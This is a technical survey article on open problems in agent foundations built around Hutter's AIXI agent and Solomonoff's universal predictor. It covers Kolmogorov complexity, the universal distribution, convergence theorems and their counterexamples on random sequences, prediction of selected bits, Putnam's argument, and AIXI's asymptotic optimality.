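# Open problems in agent foundations based on AIXI

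## Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent, 1964 to 2005

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It defines how a system with unlimited computing power could maximize its expected reward in a world about which it knows nothing in advance. The agent treats every computer program that could be producing its experience as a hypothesis about the world, gives shorter programs more weight, drops each program that experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the programs that remain. No computer can carry this out. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) compares the model's role to that of minimax, the optimal strategy for two-player games such as chess. Nobody can compute minimax for a full game, yet most game programs approximate it.

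AIXI also matters in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that seeks exact accounts of what an agent is, what it can know about its surroundings and itself, and how a very capable one would behave. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) calls the AIXI framework the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but adds that a significant gap still separates it from AI practice. Hutter is a co-author, so this assessment is not entirely disinterested. Researchers have not settled whether AIXI's predictions and actions become good in the worlds it might meet, whether the model can describe an agent that is part of its world, or what theorems about an incomputable ideal imply for systems that people build.

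AIXI combines two theories that previously had little connection. Sequential decision theory, founded by John von Neumann and Richard Bellman in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Algorithmic information theory, begun by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s, provides a way to assign probabilities when they are unknown. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* used these probabilities in sequential decision theory.

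### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer, in which a finite table of rules controls a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other. It reads a description of the other machine, then that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would produce. A universal machine in effect defines a programming language, and the bits it reads are a program. The theory uses one fixed universal machine, U, as its reference machine and measures each hypothesis by the length of the program that expresses it on U.

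The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A very short program can output a string of one million ones, but the shortest program that outputs a record of one million coin flips almost always has to contain more or less the whole record.

Changing U changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates one language into the other. K is also incomputable. Running more and more programs and recording each shorter one that prints x gives better and better upper bounds. But a short program that is still running may yet print x, and there is no general way to determine whether it will.

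### The universal distribution

In 1964, Solomonoff worked on how to assign a probability to the next bit in a sequence from an unknown source. The difficulty is finding a prior probability for every finite string. Given those priors, the probability that a 1 follows x is the prior probability of x1 (x with a 1 added) divided by that of x.

Take a universal machine of the monotone kind, which reads its program from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and never erases anything it has written. Feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The universal distribution M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

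M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that complete x with their last bit, so that no sequence of flips counts twice. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that the flips spell out p, which is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a 20-bit program.

Choosing the program at random, instead of the output, makes learning possible. If coin flips produced the sequence directly, a run of a thousand zeros would have probability 2^(−1000), and after 999 zeros the next bit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the flips instead supply the program, the run is at least as probable as the shortest program that prints zeros, which may be a few dozen bits long. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes only one thing about the world, that our history is computed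 by a program and that this program, rather than the history itself, is uniformly random.

M loses some probability when a string is extended, which causes problems later. Some programs print 00 and then run forever without printing another symbol. They add to M(00) but to neither M(000) nor M(001), so M(000) + M(001) is less than M(00). This makes M a semimeasure, which is a function ν that assigns at most 1 to the empty string and satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every x. For a probability measure, both conditions hold with equality. The difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1) is called the semimeasure loss after x. If ν(00) = 1/4, ν(000) = 1/8 and ν(001) = 1/16, the loss after 00 is 1/16.

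No procedure can pick out the programs that never fall silent, because that would require knowing of every program whether it will print again. But a procedure can list all monotone machines, including those that fall silent. Each machine, fed with coin flips, yields a semimeasure that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate its values from below, with no known error at any stage. M itself is an example. A program can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the estimate once a program p has produced an output beginning with x. The estimate never falls, and it tends to M(x). In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis written under Hutter, Leike (2016) gives the modern form of these definitions and notes that, conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine.

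That correspondence leads to the second form of the universal distribution, a weighted average over all these semimeasures:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

Any input that makes a universal machine produce output starts with a description of some monotone machine T, and the remaining coin flips serve as random input to T. Grouping the inputs by T therefore splits M(x) into a sum, where each term is the chance that the flips begin with a description of T multiplied by the chance that T then produces x. So drawing a random program is the same as drawing a probabilistic law, favoring laws with short descriptions, and then letting that law generate the sequence.

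Hutter and most later authors set w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of ν's position in the list. Individual weights can differ a good deal between the two versions, but the resulting mixtures stay within a constant factor of each other. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the method to philosophical ideas from Epicurus (keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence), Ockham (prefer the simple ones) and Bayes (adjust the weights).

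From the second form one can read off the property on which nearly every positive result rests. Since all terms in the sum are nonnegative, M(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every x

This property is called dominance. If the true source has a complexity of 100 bits, M gives every outcome at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the true source gives it. That factor is tiny, but it stays fixed as the sequence grows, so the predictor cannot keep making large errors. In 1978 Solomonoff used this to prove a finite bound on the total expected prediction error.

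Predictions are harder to compute than M. The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approach both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates may rise and fall as one improves faster than the other. The ratio is still limit-computable, meaning that the program's successive guesses converge to the right value, but there is no way to tell when a guess is final.

### Actions, rewards and value

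Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent can affect what it observes. In the standard set-up, the agent takes an action aₜ at each step t and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets, whose observations are sensor data, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment gives a probability for each percept after any history and action.

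Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant about the past. Here the environment may depend on the entire history, and it may never return to the same state. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on later actions. The setup also assumes that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Leike remarks that this holds for a chess program but often fails for real agents, which are part of their environment and computed by it.

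Rewards over an unlimited future can add up to infinity, so the theory gives later ones less weight. A discount function assigns each step t a weight γₜ, with a finite total. Write Γₜ for the sum of the weights from step t on. The value of a policy, given a history, is then the expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … ]

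The expectation E averages over the futures that the policy and the environment produce together, starting from the history. Under geometric discounting, γₜ is the t-th power of a constant. If the constant is 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 percent of the weight. This number of steps is called the effective horizon, and a planner that ignores everything beyond it loses almost nothing.

Early papers often use a fixed lifetime of m steps instead and count every reward in it equally. The length of that lifetime can change the best policy, as an example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows. An agent can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, with a reward of 1 for each day off and 0 for each day of work. If it has 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first. An agent with no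 last day can always gain by working one more day, so it never takes the holiday and gets no reward. Hutter found no choice of horizon that was unquestionably right, but favoured a discount of 2^(−K(t)), under which the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

### AIXI's decision rule

An agent that knows its true environment μ can calculate the best policy. It works backward to the present through a tree of possible futures, averaging over percepts and maximizing over its own actions. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. AIXI is the same agent, except that it replaces μ with a universal mixture over all the environments that μ might be.

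This universal environment mixture, ξ, is the counterpart of M for agents. Here a program q takes actions as input and returns percepts:

ξ(e₁…eₜ given a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₜ with the percepts e₁…eₜ

The mixture ξ assigns probabilities only to percepts and takes actions as given. Each q is deterministic, but noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. Dominance also carries over, so up to a constant factor, ξ gives any sequence of percepts at least 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that an environment ν in the mixture gives it.

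With a lifetime of m steps, AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the parentheses after each max and Σ hold what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

The last sum runs over every program q that returns exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when U runs it on the actions a₁…aₘ. The percepts before step k are the ones the agent has actually received, so the sum excludes any program that doesn't reproduce them. Each program in the sum contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, which gives a possible future more weight when shorter programs can produce it. The square bracket is the total reward in that future from step k to step m.

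Further left, sums and maxima alternate. Σ(oₘrₘ) adds up over everything the agent might perceive at the last step, and max(aₘ) picks the best last action. The same pair of operations repeats for each earlier step back to the present, where "arg max" returns the best action itself instead of its score. Each maximum stands to the right of the sums for earlier steps, so the agent can choose each later action based on what it has seen by then.

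AIXI learns because programs that conflict with the history drop out of the sum; the formula contains no separate learning algorithm. AIXI's only settings to tune are the reference machine, the horizon, and the sets of possible actions and percepts.

AIXI assumes that the true environment is in its mixture, which learning theory calls the realizable case. Leike defends this assumption by pointing out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a finite region with finite energy holds a finite amount of information. This defence does not cover an environment that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and so is not among its own hypotheses. In 2009 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although agents whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's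 can be.

### A small example

Suppose an agent has two buttons and lives for three steps. Its reference machine is a toy on which only three programs print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| q₂ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| q₃ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weights add up to 7/8. The missing 1/8 is the weight of inputs on which the toy machine prints nothing, a small example of semimeasure loss.

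At the first step the agent presses left, as the formula recommends, and receives 0.4. Program q₁ predicted 1, so it drops out, although it was the simplest and held more than half the total weight. The other two both predicted 0.4 and keep their weights of 1/4 and 1/8. By Bayes's rule, dividing these weights by their sum, 3/8, gives posterior probabilities of 2/3 for q₂ and 1/3 for q₃.

Two steps remain. If the agent presses left again, it receives 0.4 for certain and learns nothing, since q₂ and q₃ agree about the left button. Its best final move is then to press left once more, for a total of 0.8. If it presses right instead, then with probability 2/3 it gets 0, learns that q₂ is true, and presses left for a total of 0.4. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, learns that q₃ is true, and presses right again for a total of 2. The expected total is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93, so AIXI presses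 right.

The formula omits the division by 3/8, so the comparison is between 0.35 and 0.30, which leads to the same choice. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have pressed left, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. AIXI explores here without a separate instruction to explore, because over two steps the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it.

### What Bayes-optimal means

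Now suppose q₂ is true. The agent tries the right button, gets nothing, and ends with 0.4 from the last two steps, when 0.8 was available. Its choice was still optimal given its prior. A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for ξ by definition, but it acts in only one environment. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI need not earn the most in each individual environment, even though no other agent earns more on average under this prior.

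The gap can be permanent. If we change q₂ so that pressing right also disables both buttons for good, trying the right button is worth only 1/3 × 2, about 0.67, and the agent stays with the left one. If q₃ is true, it never finds out that the right button gives more than twice the reward.

Hutter gives a starker example, with two possible environments and two possible first actions, A and B. In one environment, A leads to reward 1 forever and B to reward 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it will get reward 0 forever in one of the environments. Situations that permanently lower the reward an agent can obtain are called traps, and no policy can avoid all of them.

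Even without traps, acting is harder than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of N actions earns any reward, and each failed attempt rules out only one action. If the right action takes 20 bits to specify, any agent will fail about a million times on some version of the problem. In sequence prediction, each error cuts the surviving weight roughly in half, so the number of errors can stay proportional to the length of the true program. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so ξ can be accurate about those and still be badly wrong about the rest.

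Hutter acknowledged all this in the early papers. In the 2000 paper, he reported "certain difficulties" in proving in what sense the agent is optimal. In the 2003 exposition, he labeled the central statement, that AIXI is universally optimal, a claim and worded it as an expectation. He also suggested regarding Bayes-optimality as all that one can ask, as statisticians do with standard solutions to simple gambling problems. Theorems that compare AIXI with the informed agent AIμ would then measure how much worse AIXI does because it doesn't know the true environment. This position is consistent, but it makes AIXI's optimality rest entirely on the prior, which depends on the reference machine.

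Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, collected the theory as it then stood, and his 2009 list of open problems shows how much was still missing. For prediction, he asks whether Solomonoff's method can learn that every second bit repeats the one before it when the remaining bits are incomputable, a pattern that is obvious to people. For action, he wants a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be meaningful but weak enough for some agent to satisfy. He also asks whether the mixture should cover the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, and how to find a "natural" reference machine, which he ranks as the hardest problem. He considers the grain of truth problem the most important. Two AIXI agents that meet assign each other zero prior probability, so the convergence theorems no longer apply. Hutter thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel Prize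 or a Turing Award. The list contains much less about agents that are computed by their own world and can be damaged by it, a question that later occupied AI safety researchers. In 2009, only first attempts at scaled-down versions existed, and these had played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In 2024, Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt published a new textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which also describes open problems.

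## Convergence of the ideal predictor since 1978

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 is the main evidence that the universal distribution M predicts well. It concerns a source μ that produces bits according to a computable probability measure. After seeing a string x, the predictor gives the next bit the probability M(0 | x) of being 0, while the true probability is μ(0 | x). The difference between the two is the error at that step. The theorem limits the sum of all squared errors, over an infinite future, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce:

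Σₜ E[ (M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))² ] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

Here x stands for the first t − 1 bits, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. The inequality holds as written for a mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)). Other versions of M add a constant.

### From dominance to the error bound

As Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, points out, the proof needs only one fact about M, which is dominance. With the weight 2^(−K(μ)) for μ, taking logarithms gives

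ln( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The left side measures how much better μ predicted x than M did. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of predictions for single bits, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per bit. When this sum is averaged over the strings of a given length that μ produces, each term becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions for that bit, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. These divergences are never negative, and their total cannot exceed K(μ) · ln 2, however long the string is. The proof is completed by Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the divergence for a single bit is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities.

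The proof handles the semimeasure loss by assigning the missing probability to the bit 1. This leaves every prediction for 0 unchanged and never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds.

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,500. A 200-bit source doubles this bound, although there are 2^100 times as many programs of that length. For the 100-bit source, an inequality that Hutter and Muchnik (2007) proved in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* implies that the probability of more than about 9,000 such steps is less than 1 in 20,000. The bound on the average alone would allow a probability of up to 39 percent.

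However, Hutter (2003) stresses in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that the theorem does not determine which steps have the large errors. For example, a source that prints zeros until step one trillion and ones from then on has a short program. After nearly a trillion zeros, M assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero, so its error at the switch is close to 1. For the same reason, Hutter rejected a textbook claim that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t. The claim would follow if the error shrank steadily, but it does not have to.

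### Random sequences on which the predictor fails

A finite expected total implies that the errors tend to zero with probability 1. There can still be sequences on which they don't, but the total probability of these exceptions is zero. Some are harmless. For example, a fair coin could come up heads forever, and M would rightly stop treating it as fair. It was natural to hope that every exception is, like this one, a sequence that doesn't look as if μ had produced it.

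In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined precisely what it means for a sequence to look as if it came from μ. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Leonid Levin later showed that this is equivalent to there being a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every initial segment x, which means the evidence against μ never exceeds a fixed factor. Since M can itself define randomness, one would expect it to predict well on every random sequence, and a standard textbook stated this as a theorem. In 2003, Hutter asked whether it was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*.

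Hutter used mixtures of biased coins to show that dominance alone does not determine whether a mixture's predictions converge on every random sequence. One such mixture contains only two coins, which produce a 1 with probability 1/4 and 1/2. If about 37 percent of the bits in a sequence are ones, suitably spread out, the probabilities that the two coins assign to the bits so far always stay within a fixed factor of each other. The sequence then counts as random for both coins relative to this mixture, but the mixture's predictions cannot converge to both 1/4 and 1/2. This failure does not occur in a mixture with a coin for every rational bias, which leaves no gap between the biases. Both mixtures have the dominance property, so the answer for M had to depend on something more specific.

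Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, found a universal semimeasure for which convergence fails. Milovanov gives a short version of the construction. Let μ be the fair-coin measure, and read each infinite bit sequence as a number between 0 and 1 written in binary. Let α be Chaitin's number, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Its bits form a Martin-Löf random sequence, yet a program can approximate α from below by running all programs and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted.

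Let Q be the semimeasure that spreads probability evenly over the numbers below α and gives none to those above. It is lower semicomputable because its values rise with the approximations of α. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, a 1 in that place would make the number larger than α, so Q predicts 0 with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. If Q has a weight close enough to 1 in a universal mixture, the mixture also predicts badly infinitely often. Because α is random, the other hypotheses give its initial segments at most a constant factor more probability than a fair coin does, which is too little to correct the mixture's predictions.

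One could still object that the mixture was contrived, because it gave Q so much weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, answered this objection by proving that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. They build the sequence from the mixture M, setting the nth bit to 1 if M assigns probability above 2^(−n) to the preceding bits followed by a 0, and to 0 otherwise. The sequence stays random because this rule avoids strings to which M gives more probability than a fair coin would.

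The argument then uses a semimeasure ν that copies M but assigns zero probability to any string containing a 1 that the rule did not call for. A program can detect when M exceeds a threshold, so ν is lower semicomputable and has some fixed weight in the mixture. ν and M agree along the chosen sequence. But wherever the sequence has a 0, ν gives 1 no probability, so the mixture loses ν's share of the probability of 1. M(0 | x) + M(1 | x) therefore stays below one by a fixed margin at every 0 in the sequence. A fair coin's probabilities add to one, so M's cannot converge to them. In a longer proof, Lattimore and Hutter show that even the probability of the bit that comes next fails to converge to 1/2. Convergence would make the sequence compressible, which is impossible for a random sequence.

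Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extended the 2004 result and the first of the two 2013 results from fair coins to any computable measure whose predictions stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

The theorem of 1978 still holds, because a real coin produces one of these sequences with probability zero. Miyabe had also proved in 2011 that every universal semimeasure converges on 2-random sequences, which remain random even under tests that can use a solution to the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

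### Predictors that do converge, and the merging of opinions

Other predictors avoid the failure but have drawbacks. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a lower semicomputable semimeasure that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence but does not dominate all the others. A mixture of only computable measures also converges on these sequences. Milovanov's predictor uses a single computable measure instead of a mixture. It picks the measure Q that minimizes 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), which balances simplicity against fit, and predicts with Q until another measure has a lower value.

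The proof of convergence first rules out very complex measures, which cannot compete with the true μ, leaving only finitely many candidates. A candidate for which the sequence isn't random falls further and further behind μ. The predictions of any others must converge to those of μ, because Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that two computable measures make converging predictions on any sequence that is random for both. However, the error bound is proportional to K(μ) · 2^(1.5K(μ)). For a 100-bit source, that is about 10^47 times an unspecified constant, compared with 35 for Solomonoff's bound. Milovanov knows of no example showing that the bound must be this large.

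Vovk's theorem belongs to the wider subject of merging of opinions. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave conditions under which two forecasters who start from different probabilities almost surely come to agree as they see the same data. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) used merging to describe randomness in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*. Roughly, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable measure ν when, along that sequence, ν's next-bit forecasts merge with those of every computable measure whose expected logarithmic disadvantage against ν stays finite. Merging here means that the divergences between the forecasts have a finite sum along the sequence.

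Dominance keeps M's expected disadvantage finite, at most K(ν) · ln 2. But the characterization covers only computable probability measures, and M is neither computable nor a measure. The result hoped for in 2003 therefore holds for computable measures, and the counterexamples depend on the two ways M differs from them.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

The results so far assume that μ is computable, but a weaker assumption is often more realistic. In online classification, a learner repeatedly sees an image, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label, so the data form a sequence that alternates between images and labels. The labelling rule may be simple even if no computable distribution describes the images. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a case from Hutter's 2009 list in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each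 even bit copies the odd bit before it.

The proof from dominance fails here because it bounds only M's total disadvantage over all bits. One can compare M with the hypothesis that the odd bits are coin flips and the even bits are copies. But if M predicts the odd bits better than a coin flip would, its gains there can offset continued losses on the even bits and keep the total within the bound.

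Lattimore and colleagues proved that M can in fact fail. Their construction has three steps.

1. Find a finite string after which M expects almost nothing. Choose a number n, start with the empty string z, and run the program that approximates M from below. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit rises above 2^(−n), extend z with the opposite bit. Each extension gives up more than 2^(−n) of probability, so the process stops extending z after at most 2^n rounds. At that point M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2^(1−n). M(z) itself is much larger, because a short program that contains n can run the same process and print z as it grows. Up to a constant factor, M(z) is at least 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) is only about 2 · log₂ n or less. For n = 30, ignoring constants, M gives the two possible next bits a combined probability of about two in a million. Nearly all the weight is on programs that print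 z and then fall silent.

2. Join such strings together, making each one extreme enough to outweigh the effect of those before it. The result is an infinite sequence along which the combined probability of 0 and 1 comes arbitrarily close to zero, again and again.

3. Write every bit twice. The doubled sequence obeys the copying rule. For each program that falls silent after z there is another, longer by a constant, that prints the doubled z but leaves out the very last copy. Just before that copy is due, these silent programs hold a fixed share of the weight, so infinitely often M's probability for the correct even bit stays below one by a fixed margin.

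The failure is therefore one of semimeasure loss. M doesn't come to expect the wrong bit; it keeps reserving probability for the sequence ending. Solomonoff himself used a normalized predictor, which divides by the probability that there is a next bit at all:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / ( M(x0) + M(x1) )

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M_norm learns every computable deterministic rule of this kind. On the bits that the rule predicts, the probability M_norm gives to the correct value tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. This surprised them, since earlier results on prediction had not depended on normalization. Normalizing does not make the predictions less computable, because those of M and M_norm are both limit-computable and no better. The theorem also matters for joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

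To see why normalization works, consider the programs that print x followed by the wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, a machine can run such a program and stop at the first violation in its output. So, up to a constant factor, M gives a string that ends in its first violation no more than the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and halts. Flipping the string's last bit changes this halting probability by at most a constant factor. The correct continuation also receives weight from all the programs that go on printing. Along any infinite sequence, the halting probability becomes negligible compared with M, so the normalized probability of the wrong bit goes to zero.

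That last fact came from a private communication in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof, but their own results make one unnecessary. In their game, two players distribute probability over a tree of sequences. One puts it on violations of the rule, and the other tries to keep enough on the sequences that obey it. When the first player's moves follow the approximation of M, a computable winning strategy for the second produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Lower semicomputability is the hypothesis that was missing from the argument by dominance, and it yields a finite sum of squared errors for M_norm on the bits that the rule fixes.

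Lattimore and colleagues had hoped to bound the sum of the plain errors by the complexity of the rule, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that no such bound exists. Even for a classifier that labels everything 0, one can choose N inputs so that the total error is at least of order log N / (log log N)². In general, their bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length k of the program for the rule, and they do not know whether exponential growth is necessary. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound is only proportional to k³ · (log k)⁴.

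Another way to keep the total of plain errors bounded is to have the predictor take the inputs as given, as the universal environment mixture does with actions, and assign probabilities only to the labels.

Whether M_norm learns stochastic rules remains open. Suppose each even bit copies its predecessor with probability 0.9. No outcome contradicts this rule, so the deterministic proof, which stops a program at its first violation, does not apply. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proved the stochastic case, but only for a different predictor, whose hypotheses can use one another's output probabilities. Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether M_norm learns all rules that may run forever instead of declining to predict, and suspected that it does not.

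### Putnam's argument and what optimality justifies

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that many took to show that no method could predict well without assumptions about the source. For any computable prediction method, one can construct a sequence by choosing at each step the bit that the method considers less likely. The method never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. Because the method is computable, the sequence is too, so another computable method predicts it perfectly. Putnam aimed this argument at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction.

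The argument in its original form does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor M, because M is not computable. A sequence constructed to make M fail is not computable either, so the 1978 theorem does not cover it. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) asks whether this makes M universal, and distinguishes two meanings of the word. A method is universally reliable if it predicts almost as well as someone who knows the process that generates the data, whatever that process is. It is universally optimal if it predicts almost as well as any other prediction method, whatever the data are.

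Solomonoff's bound shows that M is reliable for computable sources. Dominance also makes M optimal in a sense that doesn't require a true source. A predictor's log loss is log₂(1/p) bits each time it gives probability p to what happens. On every sequence, computable or not, M's total log loss exceeds that of a rival ν by at most K(ν) bits, so a rival with a 100-bit program can never be more than 100 bits ahead. This guarantee is strong because the rivals include every probabilistic predictor that a computer could run.

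M's guarantee does not extend to predictors as powerful as M. With access to a solution of the halting problem, one can build a sequence where M never assigns the next bit a probability much above 1/2, while a limit-computable predictor gets every bit right. M's log loss then exceeds that predictor's by nearly a bit or more at each step, so the total gap grows without bound. A more powerful mixture has the same problem with predictors at its own level. Hutter proved that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. According to Saarinen, Sterkenburg concludes that no universally optimal learner can exist.

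M is incomputable, so it can't be run, and Hutter proved that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Every predictor that can run therefore lacks the guarantee that makes M attractive, and Putnam's argument applies in full to any computable replacement for M. One can defend M by saying that being optimal among computable predictors is enough, since nobody will ever run any other kind, but that reason also rules out using M.

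## Whether AIXI learns to act well, since 2002

Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI, but only along the path that the agent takes. As Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns to predict the rewards that follow its own actions, but in general it does not learn what other actions would have brought. An agent that always drives to work over the bridge will get better at predicting bridge traffic, but its estimate for the tunnel may stay too pessimistic forever because it never drives through the tunnel.

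Whether AIXI learns to act well depends on whether it explores enough. Hutter conjectured in his book that it would act well, at least on average over time. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report how that conjecture failed and ask what any agent could achieve instead.

### Doing well from the current position

Hutter's two mirrored environments are like a choice between two doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0, with the doors swapped in the second environment. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that takes the left door with probability p has an expected reward per step of p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them its expected reward is at most 1/2.

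Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. After m steps behind a door, the agent's regret is at least m/2 in one of the two worlds. The agent can't learn to avoid this loss, because the evidence arrives only after the choice. Leike concludes that traps make it impossible to guarantee sublinear regret (regret whose average per step tends to zero) in all environments.

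Theorists have therefore adopted a more lenient standard, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current history onward. Let Δₜ be the gap at step t between the highest value that any policy could still obtain and the value of the agent's own policy, both in the true environment. Behind the wrong door every policy gets 0, so the gap is zero. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap vanishes in every one of them, in one of three senses:

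- strong: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1
- weak: (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ) / t → 0 with probability 1
- in mean: E[Δₜ] → 0

Strong optimality implies optimality in mean and weak optimality, neither of which implies the other. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each of these steps, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least 0.1, so the gap doesn't tend to zero and the agent is not optimal in the strong sense or in mean. But the agent makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and its average gap tends to zero, so it is weakly optimal.

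By contrast, an agent that pulls the bad lever at step t with probability 1/t is strongly optimal. It makes infinitely many mistakes with probability 1, but a policy's value is an average over the agent's future random choices, and the chance of a mistake in the near future tends to zero.

### Hutter's theorem of 2002 and its condition

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls policies self-optimizing if their value converges to the best possible in every environment of a class. It proves that if any such policies exist for a countable class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture that gives each environment in the class positive weight is also self-optimizing.

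The proof is short. By definition, no policy has a higher value than the Bayes-optimal one when averaged over the mixture, so its weighted average gap is no larger than any rival's:

Σ w(ν) · gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in ν ≤ Σ w(ν) · gap of the rival in ν

All the terms are nonnegative, so the term for the true environment μ is no larger than the right-hand side. Dividing by w(μ) bounds the gap in μ. If μ has weight 1/1000 and the rival's average gap is 0.00001, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within 0.01 of the best. With discounting, posterior weights replace the prior ones, and the argument still works because, with probability 1, the posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number.

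The condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because the rival has to do well after the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. That history is hard to predict, so one usually has to prove convergence after every possible sequence of actions. The rival must get close to the best value even when it takes over late from an agent that has explored nothing, so it isn't enough that it would have explored early if it had been in charge. Lattimore and Hutter note that this makes self-optimization a substantially stronger property than strong asymptotic optimality.

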